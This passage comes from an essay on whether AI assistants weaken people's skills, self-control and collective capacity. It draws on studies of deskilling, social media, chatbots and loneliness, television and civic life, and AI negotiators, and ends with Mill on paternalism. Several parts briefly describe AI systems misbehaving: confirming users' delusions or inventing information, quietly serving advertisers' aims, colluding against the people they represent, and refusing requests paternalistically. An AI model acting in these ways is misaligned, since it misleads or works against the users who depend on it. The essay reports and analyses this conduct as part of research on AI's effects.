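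According to Anthropic's account of the study, the engineers with AI scored 50% on the quiz, while those without it scored 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, perhaps because the engineers without AI had made more mistakes and had to fix them. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

Four engineers who left all the coding to the assistant took about 19.5 minutes and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%, roughly the same score as people without AI. These groups are tiny and the engineers chose their own methods, but the figures suggest that learning while using an assistant may not take much longer than leaving the work to it.

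Experienced people could also lose skills they already have. Denton and colleagues cite a study of cancer specialists as evidence that this happens. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed 42 staff at a North American hospital group during their first year of using an AI system to plan radiation treatment. Planning became 15% faster, but a senior doctor told the researchers, "My intuition is rusting," and one planner who used to draft three or four plans by hand began stopping at one or two.

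By the ninth month, at least three planners said they had become slower at making plans by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of staff to make a plan without AI, both managed it but took longer than they used to. To stay in practice, one specialist made a plan without AI every week, and another ran a weekly bet in which whoever best predicted the system's plan won a free coffee.

The study lasted a year, far longer than any of the laboratory experiments, and followed professionals doing real work. But its evidence is mostly self-reports, with no comparison group and no test of skill before and after. The researchers also changed the software during the year, adding a display of who had made each decision and why. The study makes a loss of skill plausible but doesn't show how large or common it is.

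*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After their clinics introduced AI, their detection rate in procedures without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Critics replied that the patients seen before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection, and that the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly. These objections make it uncertain whether the doctors' skill declined.

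Neither Liu and colleagues nor Contractor and Reyes retested people more than about a week later. But Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Barcaui, *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), which found a lasting fall in performance among undergraduates who had used AI for their coursework. This result is more worrying than Contractor and Reyes's and suggests that some losses last beyond the session that caused them.

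### From minutes of arithmetic to years of effort

Liu and colleagues suggest that people get used to solving problems in seconds with AI help, so doing the next one by hand feels harder. This contrast effect might wear off within an hour or come back every time someone uses an assistant. The researchers tested people immediately, so their results can't show which. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of, which could have longer-lasting effects.

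Multiplying the effect of one session is not a valid way to estimate the effect of years of use. If people lost another 6 percentage points every day, within two weeks they would be unable to solve any of these fraction problems. The losses must level off at some point, and people may also learn to use assistants better.

The low stakes are another reason for caution. For someone on a fixed fee, skipping a fraction problem is a sensible way to finish sooner, so it is weak evidence of whether she would abandon a degree or a business. Nobody pays Joan to write, though, and nobody will complain if she stops, so in that respect the experiments resemble her book more than a job. The main difference is that she cares about trams, while the participants had little reason to care about fractions.

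The experiments also measure how people perform after the AI is taken away, which may rarely happen to Joan. While people had the assistant, they solved more problems and gave up less often. If Joan keeps hers, that result is more relevant, and it supports the optimists.

Joan would still need to notice if her assistant's transcript of the council minutes gave the wrong decade for a depot's opening. This is why the engineers' poor scores at finding faults matter more than a fall in their typing speed would. Liu and colleagues add that some simple skills are steps towards harder ones, so a child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra even if a machine can do both.

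This makes the effect on beginners especially important. The senior doctors in Ehsan and colleagues' study often knew when to distrust the system because they had spent years planning treatments without it, while some newer staff trusted it even in complex cases. Doctors whose skills have weakened can practise again, but someone who has used an assistant since the first day of training may never have had those skills. None of these studies followed such people into the years when they would be in charge.

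## What social media and chatbots show about wants people regret

If Joan watches a film every evening, her assistant could conclude that she prefers films to writing. Economists call this reasoning "revealed preference" because it treats what people choose as evidence of what they want. It works well for someone choosing between two loaves of bread, but badly for a party guest who eats a whole bowl of crisps while hoping the host will move it out of reach, because the host will take the empty bowl as a sign to refill it.

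*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a similar example to explain how a company could sincerely try to please its users, study everything they do, and still serve them badly.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Their model splits each user of an online platform into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, and the reflective self decides whether to open the app. If a video appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue.

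Suppose Joan watches short videos. While she still wants to watch, each one is worth 2 to her reflective self and takes time she could have spent on something worth 1, so she gains 1. After each video there is an 80% chance that she still wants another, so she wants five on average. If nothing tempts her impulsive self, she watches those five and gains 5.

Now suppose the platform finds videos that hook her impulsive self 75% of the time. Her reflective self still wants only five videos, but she watches another three on average, and each wastes time worth 1, so her benefit falls from 5 to 2.

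In general, v is the value of a video, W is the value of the time it takes, q is the chance that she still wants another, and p is the chance that a video hooks her:

Videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The platform could also have got her to watch eight videos by holding her interest for longer. If q rises to 87.5% and p stays at zero, her reflective self wants eight videos and gains 8.

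| Version of the app | Videos watched | Joan's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 5 |
| More tempting | 8 | 2 |
| More interesting | 8 | 8 |

A company that sees only how long Joan stays can't tell the last two versions apart. If it keeps making the videos more tempting, p eventually reaches five sixths, and she watches ten videos and gains nothing. If p rises further, her reflective self stops opening the app, so the company sees her use rise steadily and then drop to zero.

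This happens even though Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants only to make its users happy. The company mistakes time spent for enjoyment, and giving up advertising wouldn't correct that. But if the more tempting videos are also more enjoyable, Joan's benefit can rise for a while before it falls.

The model treats the reflective self's wishes as the person's real ones, though someone who enjoys an unplanned evening might disagree. It also assumes that the reflective self correctly predicts the average value of a visit, so nobody in the model keeps using an app that leaves them worse off. Real people who underestimate how long they will stay could easily keep using such an app.

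### Limits people set for themselves

One way to find out what people want on reflection is to let them restrict themselves in advance. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook advertisements. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

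The researchers gave some participants a tool for setting a daily limit on each app, starting the next day. Although they were neither required nor paid to use it, 89% did. Over 12 weeks, the group with the tool spent 22 minutes a day (16%) less on social media than the control group. On average, people were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they were happy with all the time they spent on the apps. That is about 55 cents for each hour the tool cut from their use.

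In some versions, people who reached a limit had to wait two to 20 minutes before they could extend it. Because of present bias, videos that are still a few minutes away should be less tempting than videos people can watch immediately.

The researchers also paid some people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. These people cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using social media for 12 minutes a day less than the control group, so about a fifth of the reduction had lasted. Allcott and colleagues see this as a sign of habit. Habits can be harmless, as practising the piano can be, but they worsen the effects of poor self-control, because each evening of unwanted scrolling makes the next one more likely.

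They combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. That is about twice the reduction that the limits produced, so the estimate depends on the model's assumptions as well as on what people did. It also varies widely between people, from less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants to more than 100 for 13%. Before the experiment, about 42% said they didn't want to change how much they used their phones.

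Cutting down improved how people felt only slightly. Well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations among those the researchers paid, mainly because they could concentrate better. Changes in happiness, anxiety and depression were not statistically significant. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year, while individual platforms give them benefits worth from $50 billion to more than $300 billion. People can therefore use a product more than they want to and still be better off with it.

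The participants chose to join the study, which took place early in the pandemic, before short videos became so widespread. The researchers also guided them through setting their limits. Most phones and platforms already offer similar tools, but people rarely use them, so the 89% reflects what people do when someone asks them how much time they want to spend, and an assistant could ask them that.

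### Apps people use because others do

A time limit doesn't help a student who would happily leave Instagram if her friends left too. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation, in which people use a product because others do but would prefer that it didn't exist.

Researchers asked American college students to put a price on closing their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks. Students first priced leaving while everyone else stayed. They then priced leaving when the researchers had also asked the other participating students at their university to leave. Finally, they said how much they would pay, or need to be paid, for all the participants to leave together.

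To encourage honest answers about leaving by themselves, the researchers told students that a computer would draw a random offer. If the offer was higher than a student's price, she could be selected to leave and would receive that amount. Exaggerating her price couldn't raise the payment, but it could make her miss a deal she would have liked. For the last question, one randomly chosen student would decide for everyone, and the researchers would pay each of the others just enough to make up for leaving.

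| Average price for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Leaving when others have been asked to | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

These answers are consistent if being the only one without TikTok is worse than either using it or having no one use it. If a world without TikTok is worth $0 to the average user, using it is worth −$24 and being the only one without it is worth −$79. Students who didn't use TikTok gave similar answers. On average, they would pay $65 for the users to leave.

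Users disagreed more than the averages suggest. Bursztyn and colleagues found that 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay for everyone to leave. The median Instagram user would need to be paid $10, so only a large minority of Instagram users were in the trap. The researchers also asked students about map apps, which people don't use to keep up with friends, and found that students still valued them when everyone would have to give them up together.

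The researchers asked users who would prefer a world without the platform why they stayed. The most common reason was fear of missing out, cited by 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users. On TikTok, 33% cited addiction, compared with 11% on Instagram.

The study is better evidence that a trap exists than of how large it is, partly because the sample is a serious limitation. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users whom the researchers approached agreed to take part, and the main results come from 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, most of them women. No students left the platforms together, because that required two thirds of the students at a university to join the study. When asked directly, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the platform, a different pattern from the main results.

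Agreeing to leave together might not be enough to keep people off a platform. The average TikTok user still wanted to be paid $39 to leave even when the researchers had asked the others to go, so people who had promised to stay away would be tempted to return. An assistant that followed each student's considered preference would not solve the problem either, because a student may think carefully about Instagram and still decide to stay for as long as her friends do.

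### Chats that people enjoy at the time

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked some French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that the trial had 12,365 participants and that those who talked to AI enjoyed the conversations. But they ended the month lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the control group, and they ate more dinners alone.

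The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so this is good evidence that asking people to have such chats made them worse off. It is weaker evidence about people who choose to have them, because someone who would rather not discuss her life with a machine may feel worse for having to do it every day. Most people also use assistants for other things. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* describes an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, the vast majority of which showed no signs of emotional engagement.

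The same project included a four-week trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT. The researchers randomly varied whether people typed or spoke and whether they had personal conversations. Their first summary reported some differences between the groups, but the final analysis found no significant effects on loneliness, socialising or dependence. Since everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, it can't show whether they would have been better off without it. People who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse, though they may have used it more because they were already struggling. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study suggesting that loneliness leads people to chatbots and that using them may then make people lonelier.

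Shorter studies have been more favourable to chatbots. In the experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), a 15-minute chat with a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* The researchers found a similar benefit when people chatted every day for a week. This is compatible with the French result if chatting makes an evening less lonely but, over a month, replaces a few dinners with friends. Zhao and colleagues' experiment, in which people became slightly less lonely when they gave up AI, supports that explanation.

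A trial with university students compared a chatbot with human company. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the chatbot reduced negative mood, but after two weeks only students who had texted another student felt less lonely. This was despite the chatbot expressing more empathy than the human partners. Students with a human partner were also the most likely to keep up the routine once the study ended, so people don't always prefer whatever soothes them fastest. But the researchers had found those partners for them, and outside a study lonely people usually have to find their own.

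### Approval and later regret

Developers who train assistants on ratings need to know whether people approve of answers that harm their later interests. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in conversations with Claude. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

Researchers used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might give people false beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions. Some users, for example, repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent its messages unchanged. Severe cases were rare. The most common severe kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or gave invented information, occurred in about one conversation in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations about relationships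 and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind.

The researchers then studied more than 500,000 exchanges that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People approved of the riskier exchanges more often than average. Approval was well below average among users who had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, often because they already regretted what they had done. But it was still above average among users who had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know they had anything to regret.

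These ratings are limited evidence, because few conversations get one and the people who give them may be unusual. The researchers also couldn't see how the same person would have rated a more cautious answer. And handing over a decision isn't always a mistake. Someone who has agonised for a week over a message to her sister may be grateful for a draft, even a year later.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would reward risky answers. They created 360 prompts that were likely to produce such answers, had Claude write 32 replies to each, and used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick the best. Picking from more replies changed the riskiness of the chosen answer little. This is mildly reassuring, because users' ratings suggest a strong preference for risky answers, and the reward model's scores did not show one. However, Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful,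 honest and harmless answers, and it still did not reliably reject the risky ones.

### What advertising and subscriptions reward

Developers also have to earn money. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would bring advertising to ChatGPT, where most users pay nothing. Answering their questions takes computing power that the company pays for and, without advertising, brings in money only if they later subscribe. Advertising changes this, because a longer conversation gives the company more chances to show an advert.

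In the example with short videos, a platform that earns a fixed amount per video would make 60% more from the tempting version than from the original, even though Joan gains less from it. A subscription reverses the incentive because, on reflection, Joan would pay up to 5 for the original version, up to 8 for the more interesting one, and no more than 2 for the tempting one.

Real subscriptions protect people less than this suggests. Customers forget to cancel, and a company may judge their satisfaction by how often they return, which is the error Kleinberg and colleagues describe. Some subscription video services still start the next episode automatically. An AI company that charges a flat fee does have another reason not to prolong conversations, since each extra answer costs it money.

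Advertising doesn't have to reward long conversations either. A shop may pay most to reach someone who is about to buy a television, and that person may need only one good answer. The company running the assistant would then be tempted to influence what she buys. If advertisers' payments secretly changed the answer, the assistant would be serving a hidden aim and would no longer be aligned, even in the narrow sense.

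### How assistants differ from feeds

A feed selects and plays the next video automatically, while an assistant usually waits for a request. Typing that request gives Joan's reflective self a chance to stop, which lowers p in the two-selves model. Many requests also leave nothing further to ask. For example, once Joan knows which depot the number 6 tram used, she has no reason to ask again.

This difference shrinks if the assistant ends every answer by offering to do something else, or starts work before anyone asks, as OpenAI's "dots" do. But an unprompted message could just as easily remind Joan about her book as suggest a film.

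Assistants can also help people spend less time on feeds. Joan could ask for a weekly summary of her tram society's Facebook group instead of opening the app and risking getting drawn into the videos. That would help people who stay on a platform for information, but it would do less for students who stay on Instagram because they fear being left out, since reading a summary of one party wouldn't get them invited to the next.

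People may also regret different things about feeds and chatbots. Someone who overuses a feed mostly loses time, and a daily limit can reduce that loss. Sharma and colleagues found regrets about messages and decisions, which can take very little time. If Joan's assistant writes a chapter in two minutes and she later wishes she had written it herself, a time limit wouldn't have helped her, and the company couldn't have told from her short session that anything was wrong.

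## Whether individual habits add up to a collective loss

A town whose residents rarely finish anything may still get its flood barrier, depending on how the project combines their efforts. One good engineer can design the barrier even if her neighbours do nothing to help. Paying for it depends on everyone's total contribution, so small reductions by many people add up. If each household maintains its own stretch of riverbank, one careless household can undo everyone else's work, because the river floods the town at the lowest point of its banks.

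Good habits don't guarantee success either. The farmers upstream who refuse to sell their land may be very patient people who plan thirty years ahead, and that may be why they want to keep it for their children. Patience helps people wait for their own rewards, but the barrier requires the farmers to give up land for other people's benefit. So we can't tell what will happen to a town from evidence about Joan's evenings or about people who skip fraction problems.

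Assistants are too new for there to be good evidence of their effects on whole communities. The best-studied earlier case is television, which also gives people immediate enjoyment. It reached some places before others for reasons that had little to do with the people living there.

### Television in Indonesian villages

Comparing people who watch a lot of television with everyone else would reveal little about its effects, because people with few friends may watch more television as a result. In *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, Olken (2009) instead compared villages in East and Central Java whose reception differed because of mountains, which can block channels that a similar village nearby receives. He surveyed more than 600 villages and compared those in the same district. Villages with good and bad reception had appeared much alike before private television arrived.

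Each extra channel was associated with 14 more minutes a day of television and radio. Places with good television reception usually have good radio reception too, so Olken couldn't separate their effects. Each extra channel was also associated with 7% fewer social groups, or about 12 of the 179 in an average village, and 11% lower attendance at group meetings. Over three months, that is about one fewer meeting per adult and 21 more hours of watching and listening. The share of people who said that most people can be trusted was also about 4 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 25%, and a lack of free time wouldn't explain that difference.

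Every village was building a road at the time, so Olken could check whether a shared project suffered. Surveyors attended the meetings where villagers planned the road and reviewed the spending, and engineers estimated what the road had cost. On average, about a quarter of the money was missing. Each extra channel went with 3% lower attendance at these meetings, and local leaders were more likely than ordinary residents to stay away. But the same number of people spoke, they raised corruption as often, and no more money went missing. If anything, less went missing, though that result depends on which villages Olken included.

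This is good evidence that a few committed people can carry a project. But the road was an easy test, because the national government paid for it with a World Bank loan. Olken measured whether money disappeared while villagers built the road, not whether anyone was still maintaining it ten years later. The groups that declined most included neighbourhood associations, school committees and volunteers who maintain shared infrastructure.

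A second comparison supports the finding on participation. Outside the capital, Indonesia had only a state-run channel until 1993, when private channels began to spread. Between 1991 and 2003, each extra channel an area gained lowered the chance that a resident took part in any social organisation by 2.4 percentage points. However, the average village had more kinds of organisation in 2003 than in 1990, so television probably slowed a rise that had other causes.

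The Java results also depend on who reported reception. When Olken used village heads' reports instead of residents', he found no significant effect on viewing time or the number of groups. This may be because village heads were asked only whether a channel reached the village, not whether the picture was clear enough to watch.

### Entertainment television in Italy

Some effects may take decades to appear. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2017) examines Mediaset, the network owned by the businessman Silvio Berlusconi. Its signal reached about half of Italians in 1985 and nearly all by the end of 1990. Mediaset showed soap operas, cartoons, quizzes and sport, with no news until 1991, while the state broadcaster focused on news and educational programmes.

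Durante and colleagues compared places in the same area that had stronger and weaker Mediaset signals in 1985, adjusting for how strong each signal would have been with no hills in the way. Almost everyone could soon watch Mediaset, so this comparison estimates the effect of getting entertainment television a few years earlier than nearby places. It can't show what Italy would have been like without entertainment television.

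Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994. His party won about 1 percentage point more of the vote in places that had received Mediaset early, and the gap lasted until 2008. But choosing one politician over another isn't a loss of collective capacity, and voters may have had good reasons for their choice.

The results on skills and civic life are more relevant. Among people who were under 10 in 1985, a Mediaset signal one standard deviation stronger lowered adult numeracy by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 40th, and literacy by about a fifth. They were also 13 percentage points less likely to be interested in politics and 10 points less likely to belong to a voluntary association. Durante and colleagues found no comparable effects on people who were older when Mediaset arrived. Viewers over 55 also moved towards Berlusconi, but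 apparently because they stayed loyal to Mediaset and later watched its news, which favoured him.

The findings on skills are less secure than those on votes. The skills test covered 4,598 people, only some of whom were children in 1985, and the researchers had to use where each person lived in 2012, which may not be where they grew up. But tests that young men took for military service gave similar results. These figures come from a working paper, and Durante and colleagues' 2019 journal article reaches the same broad conclusions.

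The type of programme seems to matter too, since Durante and colleagues cite research in which educational television helped children's skills. An assistant could resemble either kind of programme, because it can explain fractions to a child or do her homework for her. If its effects resemble Mediaset's, most adults will go on running their town as well as before. The loss will appear a few decades later, when people who learned less as children and care less about public life replace them.

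### A game about future generations

The damage from a decline in public spirit depends partly on how a community makes decisions. In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) tested this with a game in which one generation can ruin all later ones.

In one game, five people share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take a total of 50 or less, the pool refills for the next group of five. If they take more, the pool is gone and every later group gets nothing. After each group, there is an 80% chance of another. Players gain nothing by holding back, because the people who benefit come later and can't give them anything in return.

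When each player decided alone, 68% took a fair share of 10 units or less. Even so, only four of the 18 pools that continued to a second generation had refilled. Two were left in the third generation and none in the fourth. In another 20 games, the players voted on how much to take, and everyone had to take the median of the five votes. All 20 pools survived for as long as their games lasted.

A post on the blog of the Uehiro Centre, an ethics centre at Oxford, discusses the experiment but leaves open whether the vote made more people feel responsible for the future or gave power to those who already did. A simple calculation suggests that it mainly gave power to those who already did. Suppose each player takes either a fair share of 10 or the full 20. The pool then survives without a vote only if all five players are fair, while three fair players are enough if there is a vote.

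| Players who choose a fair share | Chance the pool survives one generation, deciding alone | Chance with a binding vote |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 53% | 99% |
| 68% | 15% | 81% |
| 50% | 3% | 50% |
| 40% | 1% | 32% |

When 68% of players choose a fair share, the vote alone raises the pool's chance of survival from 15% to 81%. In the experiment, the vote also raised the proportion of fair players to 88%, perhaps because nobody had to fear being the only one to hold back. With that many fair players, the pool's chance of survival is 99%. Over five generations, the chance of survival is about one in three at 81% per generation and better than nine in ten at 99%.

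The vote has to bind everyone. Hauser and colleagues tried a version in which three players followed the median of their own votes and the other two took what they liked. In simulations based on the players' choices, 84% of pools survived 15 generations when the vote bound all five players, compared with 1.5% when it bound only three. A town has the same problem if the farmers upstream live outside its boundaries and can ignore its decisions.

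Real institutions are harder to create than the one in this experiment. The researchers supplied the voting rule, enforced it at no cost to the players, and told everyone exactly how much they could safely take. A town preparing for floods has to persuade the losing side to accept the vote, and it needs someone who can work out how high the water will rise.

### Patient people and rich countries

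Comparing countries can also show whether people's habits are linked to what their society achieves. *Patience and Comparative Development* (Sunde, Dohmen and colleagues, 2022) uses a survey that asked 80,000 people in 76 countries to choose between a payment today and a larger one in a year. Differences in average patience statistically account for about 40% of the variation between countries in the logarithm of income per person.

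Patience is linked to income much more strongly between countries than within them. One standard deviation more patience goes with 5.6 times the income among countries, but only 19% more among regions of the same country and 5% more among individuals. Errors in measuring individuals' patience probably explain some of this difference, but Sunde and colleagues argue that these errors can't explain all of it.

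Their explanation is that patient people make each other more productive. Someone who studies for longer becomes more productive and also makes the skills and equipment of those around her more useful. In their economic model, these spillovers can nearly reproduce the pattern. If this is right, a small loss of patience in each person could do a lot of harm to a country, which would support the pessimists.

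But a country's institutions could also make its people both richer and more patient. ECONtribute's *World Savings Day on October 30*, a press release about the research, lists political stability and education among the things that may contribute to patience. Anyone who has seen inflation destroy their savings would be sensible to take the money today. The link remained when Sunde and colleagues adjusted for inflation, education and the quality of institutions, but such measures are imperfect, and the researchers describe their analysis as correlational.

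The survey's questions were also about money, but the present bias that stops Joan from writing seems to be stronger for effort than for money. The survey is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to a country if assistants made its people more likely to put things off.

### Whether better advisers make cooperation easier

Unlike television, an assistant can negotiate for its users. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks a lot depends on whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes more capable together, but he isn't certain which will happen. In these problems, everyone would gain if they all did their part, but each person has a reason not to.

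The optimistic answer draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people can bargain their way to a good outcome if it is clear who owns what and bargaining costs little. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to dramatically reduce the costs of searching, negotiating and making deals. Krier bases a hopeful vision of society on this idea in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Obadia (2026), in a research plan for the British funding agency ARIA, adds that agents could cheaply check whether people keep their agreements.

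Suppose the barrier would be worth 0.1 to each of 1,000 households, but building it requires land from five farmers who each value theirs at 10. The households would gain 100 and the farmers would lose 50, so a deal could leave everyone better off. But if reaching an agreement takes time and trouble worth 0.06 to each household, the total of 60 exceeds the net gain of 50. If assistants reduce that to 0.005 per household, the total falls to 5 and the deal becomes worthwhile.

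People can still bargain hard when bargaining is cheaper. The households can now offer up to 95 for the land. If each farmer tells his assistant to accept nothing below 20, the farmers together demand 100 and the deal fails. A capable assistant could make this more likely by finding ways to commit to the demand that are unavailable to a neighbour bargaining in person.

Duvenaud imagines rival communities in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might end the race, or they might compete to be the first to make a threat they can't take back. The side with the weaker diplomat might also reject a complicated power-sharing deal for fear of losing out in the end.

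The households have their own reason to hold back, since each would be better off if the others paid. *The AI Layoff Trap* finds a similar problem in a model of firms that automate too much. Each firm's automation harms the others, but each would gain by breaking an agreement to limit it, even if negotiation cost nothing. In such cases, monitoring helps only if someone can punish those who cheat. Researchers have begun to study whether AI agents could bind themselves to agreements. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces bargaining tasks in which agents negotiate and carry out their own contracts.

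Agents could also cooperate at other people's expense. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) lists collusion, along with conflict and miscoordination, among the ways markets of AI agents can fail. For example, the five farmers' assistants might quietly agree on a price that takes almost all of the town's gain.

Access to good advice may be unequal too. A reader replying to Krier on the Cosmos Institute's site objects that using contracts for everything might favour the rich, who would have better agents. Duvenaud also worries that some powerful AI systems may not represent people at all. He compares humanity to monkeys living in a valuable forest. Their human representatives argue sincerely for them but gradually lose out to humans who are free to pursue their own wealth.

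### Experiments with AI negotiators and mediators

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each person valued the colours differently, so a trade could benefit both sides, but nobody knew the others' values. In one game they could use an AI adviser that recommended moves, in another a coach that commented on their plans, and in a third a delegate that made the move for them.

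In an earlier study, groups without AI had achieved 54% of the largest possible gain. Access to an adviser or a coach made no clear difference. Access to a delegate raised the gain by about 8 percentage points, but that result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons. An increase of that size would also put these groups slightly above the 60% that AI agents achieved in simulations without people, so part of it may be due to chance.

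Zhu and colleagues think the adviser failed because people changed or ignored its suggestions. In the adviser games, accepted trades that began with the AI's help created about 20% more value than accepted trades that people proposed alone. But the AI took about ten of the 60 seconds in each turn, which left people less time to consider its advice. When asked which they would use again, 44% of people chose the adviser and 19% chose the delegate.

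If the gain from AI delegates is real, a town might reach better agreements by letting them negotiate, but its residents might get less practice at reaching agreements themselves.

Mediators leave the decision with people. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play a seller in an angry dispute with an AI buyer over a basketball jersey. Each dispute had an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator, or no mediator.

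Sellers wrote less angrily after the AI mediator's messages, and the AI suggested trade-offs far more often than the human mediators did. But 47% of the disputes with an AI mediator ended with someone walking away, compared with 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one. These differences could easily be due to chance. Calmer people may find it easier to agree, but this experiment was too small to show whether they do.

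The most encouraging results come from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that reads people's opinions on a political question, drafts a statement the group might accept, and revises it after they criticise it. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the system was better than human mediators at helping people find common ground, and it left groups less divided than before. But agreeing on a statement doesn't require anyone to give anything up, so the farmers could sign one about the importance of flood protection and still refuse to sell.

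None of these experiments answers Duvenaud's question. They involved small groups and low stakes, and nobody had to keep a promise for years. They also didn't test what happens when one side has a much better AI than the other.

### Which parts of collective capacity are exposed

Skills and knowledge seem most at risk. A council can approve a barrier in an evening, but engineers take years to gain experience. The council can pay for apprenticeships if somebody notices the coming shortage years in advance. That would be difficult if the shortage began in childhood, as the Italian results suggest it could.

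Sustained effort seems vulnerable where it depends on volunteers, as it did in Java. A town can hire a maintenance crew instead, who will turn up whether or not they feel public-spirited, but its residents must then be willing to keep paying for the crew through years without a flood.

Choosing a long-term goal and coordinating to reach it depend more on institutions than on individual habits. In Hauser and colleagues' game, players who were mostly fair still lost the shared pool when each decided alone. Assistants could make coordination easier or harder, but even if they negotiate a deal well, someone still has to enforce it.

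But institutions can't fully protect a society from a change in its people, because people have to set them up and defend them. Institutions may also weaken if Kulveit and colleagues are right that governments will come to need their citizens less. A binding vote protects future generations only while most voters care about them, and once those voters are in the minority, it forces them to help empty the pool.

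## The case for doing what the user asks

Even if helpful assistants make humanity less able to pursue long-term goals, that doesn't mean they should help less. Joan is an adult, and a software company has no obvious right to decide how she spends her evening.

*SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models to follow a written specification, includes a rule based on this view. Under the rule, the model should point out risks the user may not have considered and then respect the user's choice, because the user has to live with the consequences.

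### Mill on liberty and practice

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force or social pressure against an adult only to prevent harm to others. He thought a person's own good was a good reason to argue or plead with them, but not a sufficient reason to compel them. He even allowed people to press unwanted advice on someone, as long as that person made the final decision. An assistant that asked Joan about her book every night might irritate her, but it wouldn't violate Mill's principle.

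Mill argued for leaving people alone because he thought it served their lasting interests; he did not appeal to an abstract right. Each person cares most about her own life and knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does. Outsiders have to rely on general assumptions, which may be false, or true of most people but not of her. Mill thought the best argument against public interference in private life was that the public would probably interfere wrongly and in the wrong place.

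He also thought that people develop the abilities they need to plan their own lives only by using them. These include gathering information, foreseeing consequences, deciding, and having the self-control to stick to a decision. If an assistant refused to find Joan a film until she had written a page, she would get some practice at writing but none at making herself write.

This argument also counts against some of what people ask assistants to do. Mill imagined machines in human form that could build houses, grow corn and even say prayers, and thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange people for them. Joan can ask her assistant to transcribe council minutes and still decide what to make of them, but if she asks it to decide what her book should argue, she gives up the practice in making choices that Mill valued. His reasons favour an assistant that offers her several arguments and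 explains them, but they don't give anyone the authority to force her to choose for herself.

In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin found two arguments against interference in Mill, one about consequences and one about the value of free choice itself. The first creates only a presumption, because interfering will sometimes do more good than harm. The second is stronger but still allows exceptions. Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery, for example, because that would end their freedom to choose.

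### When a refusal is paternalism

Dworkin later set out three conditions for paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism*. An act or omission is paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented to it, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will do that person good.

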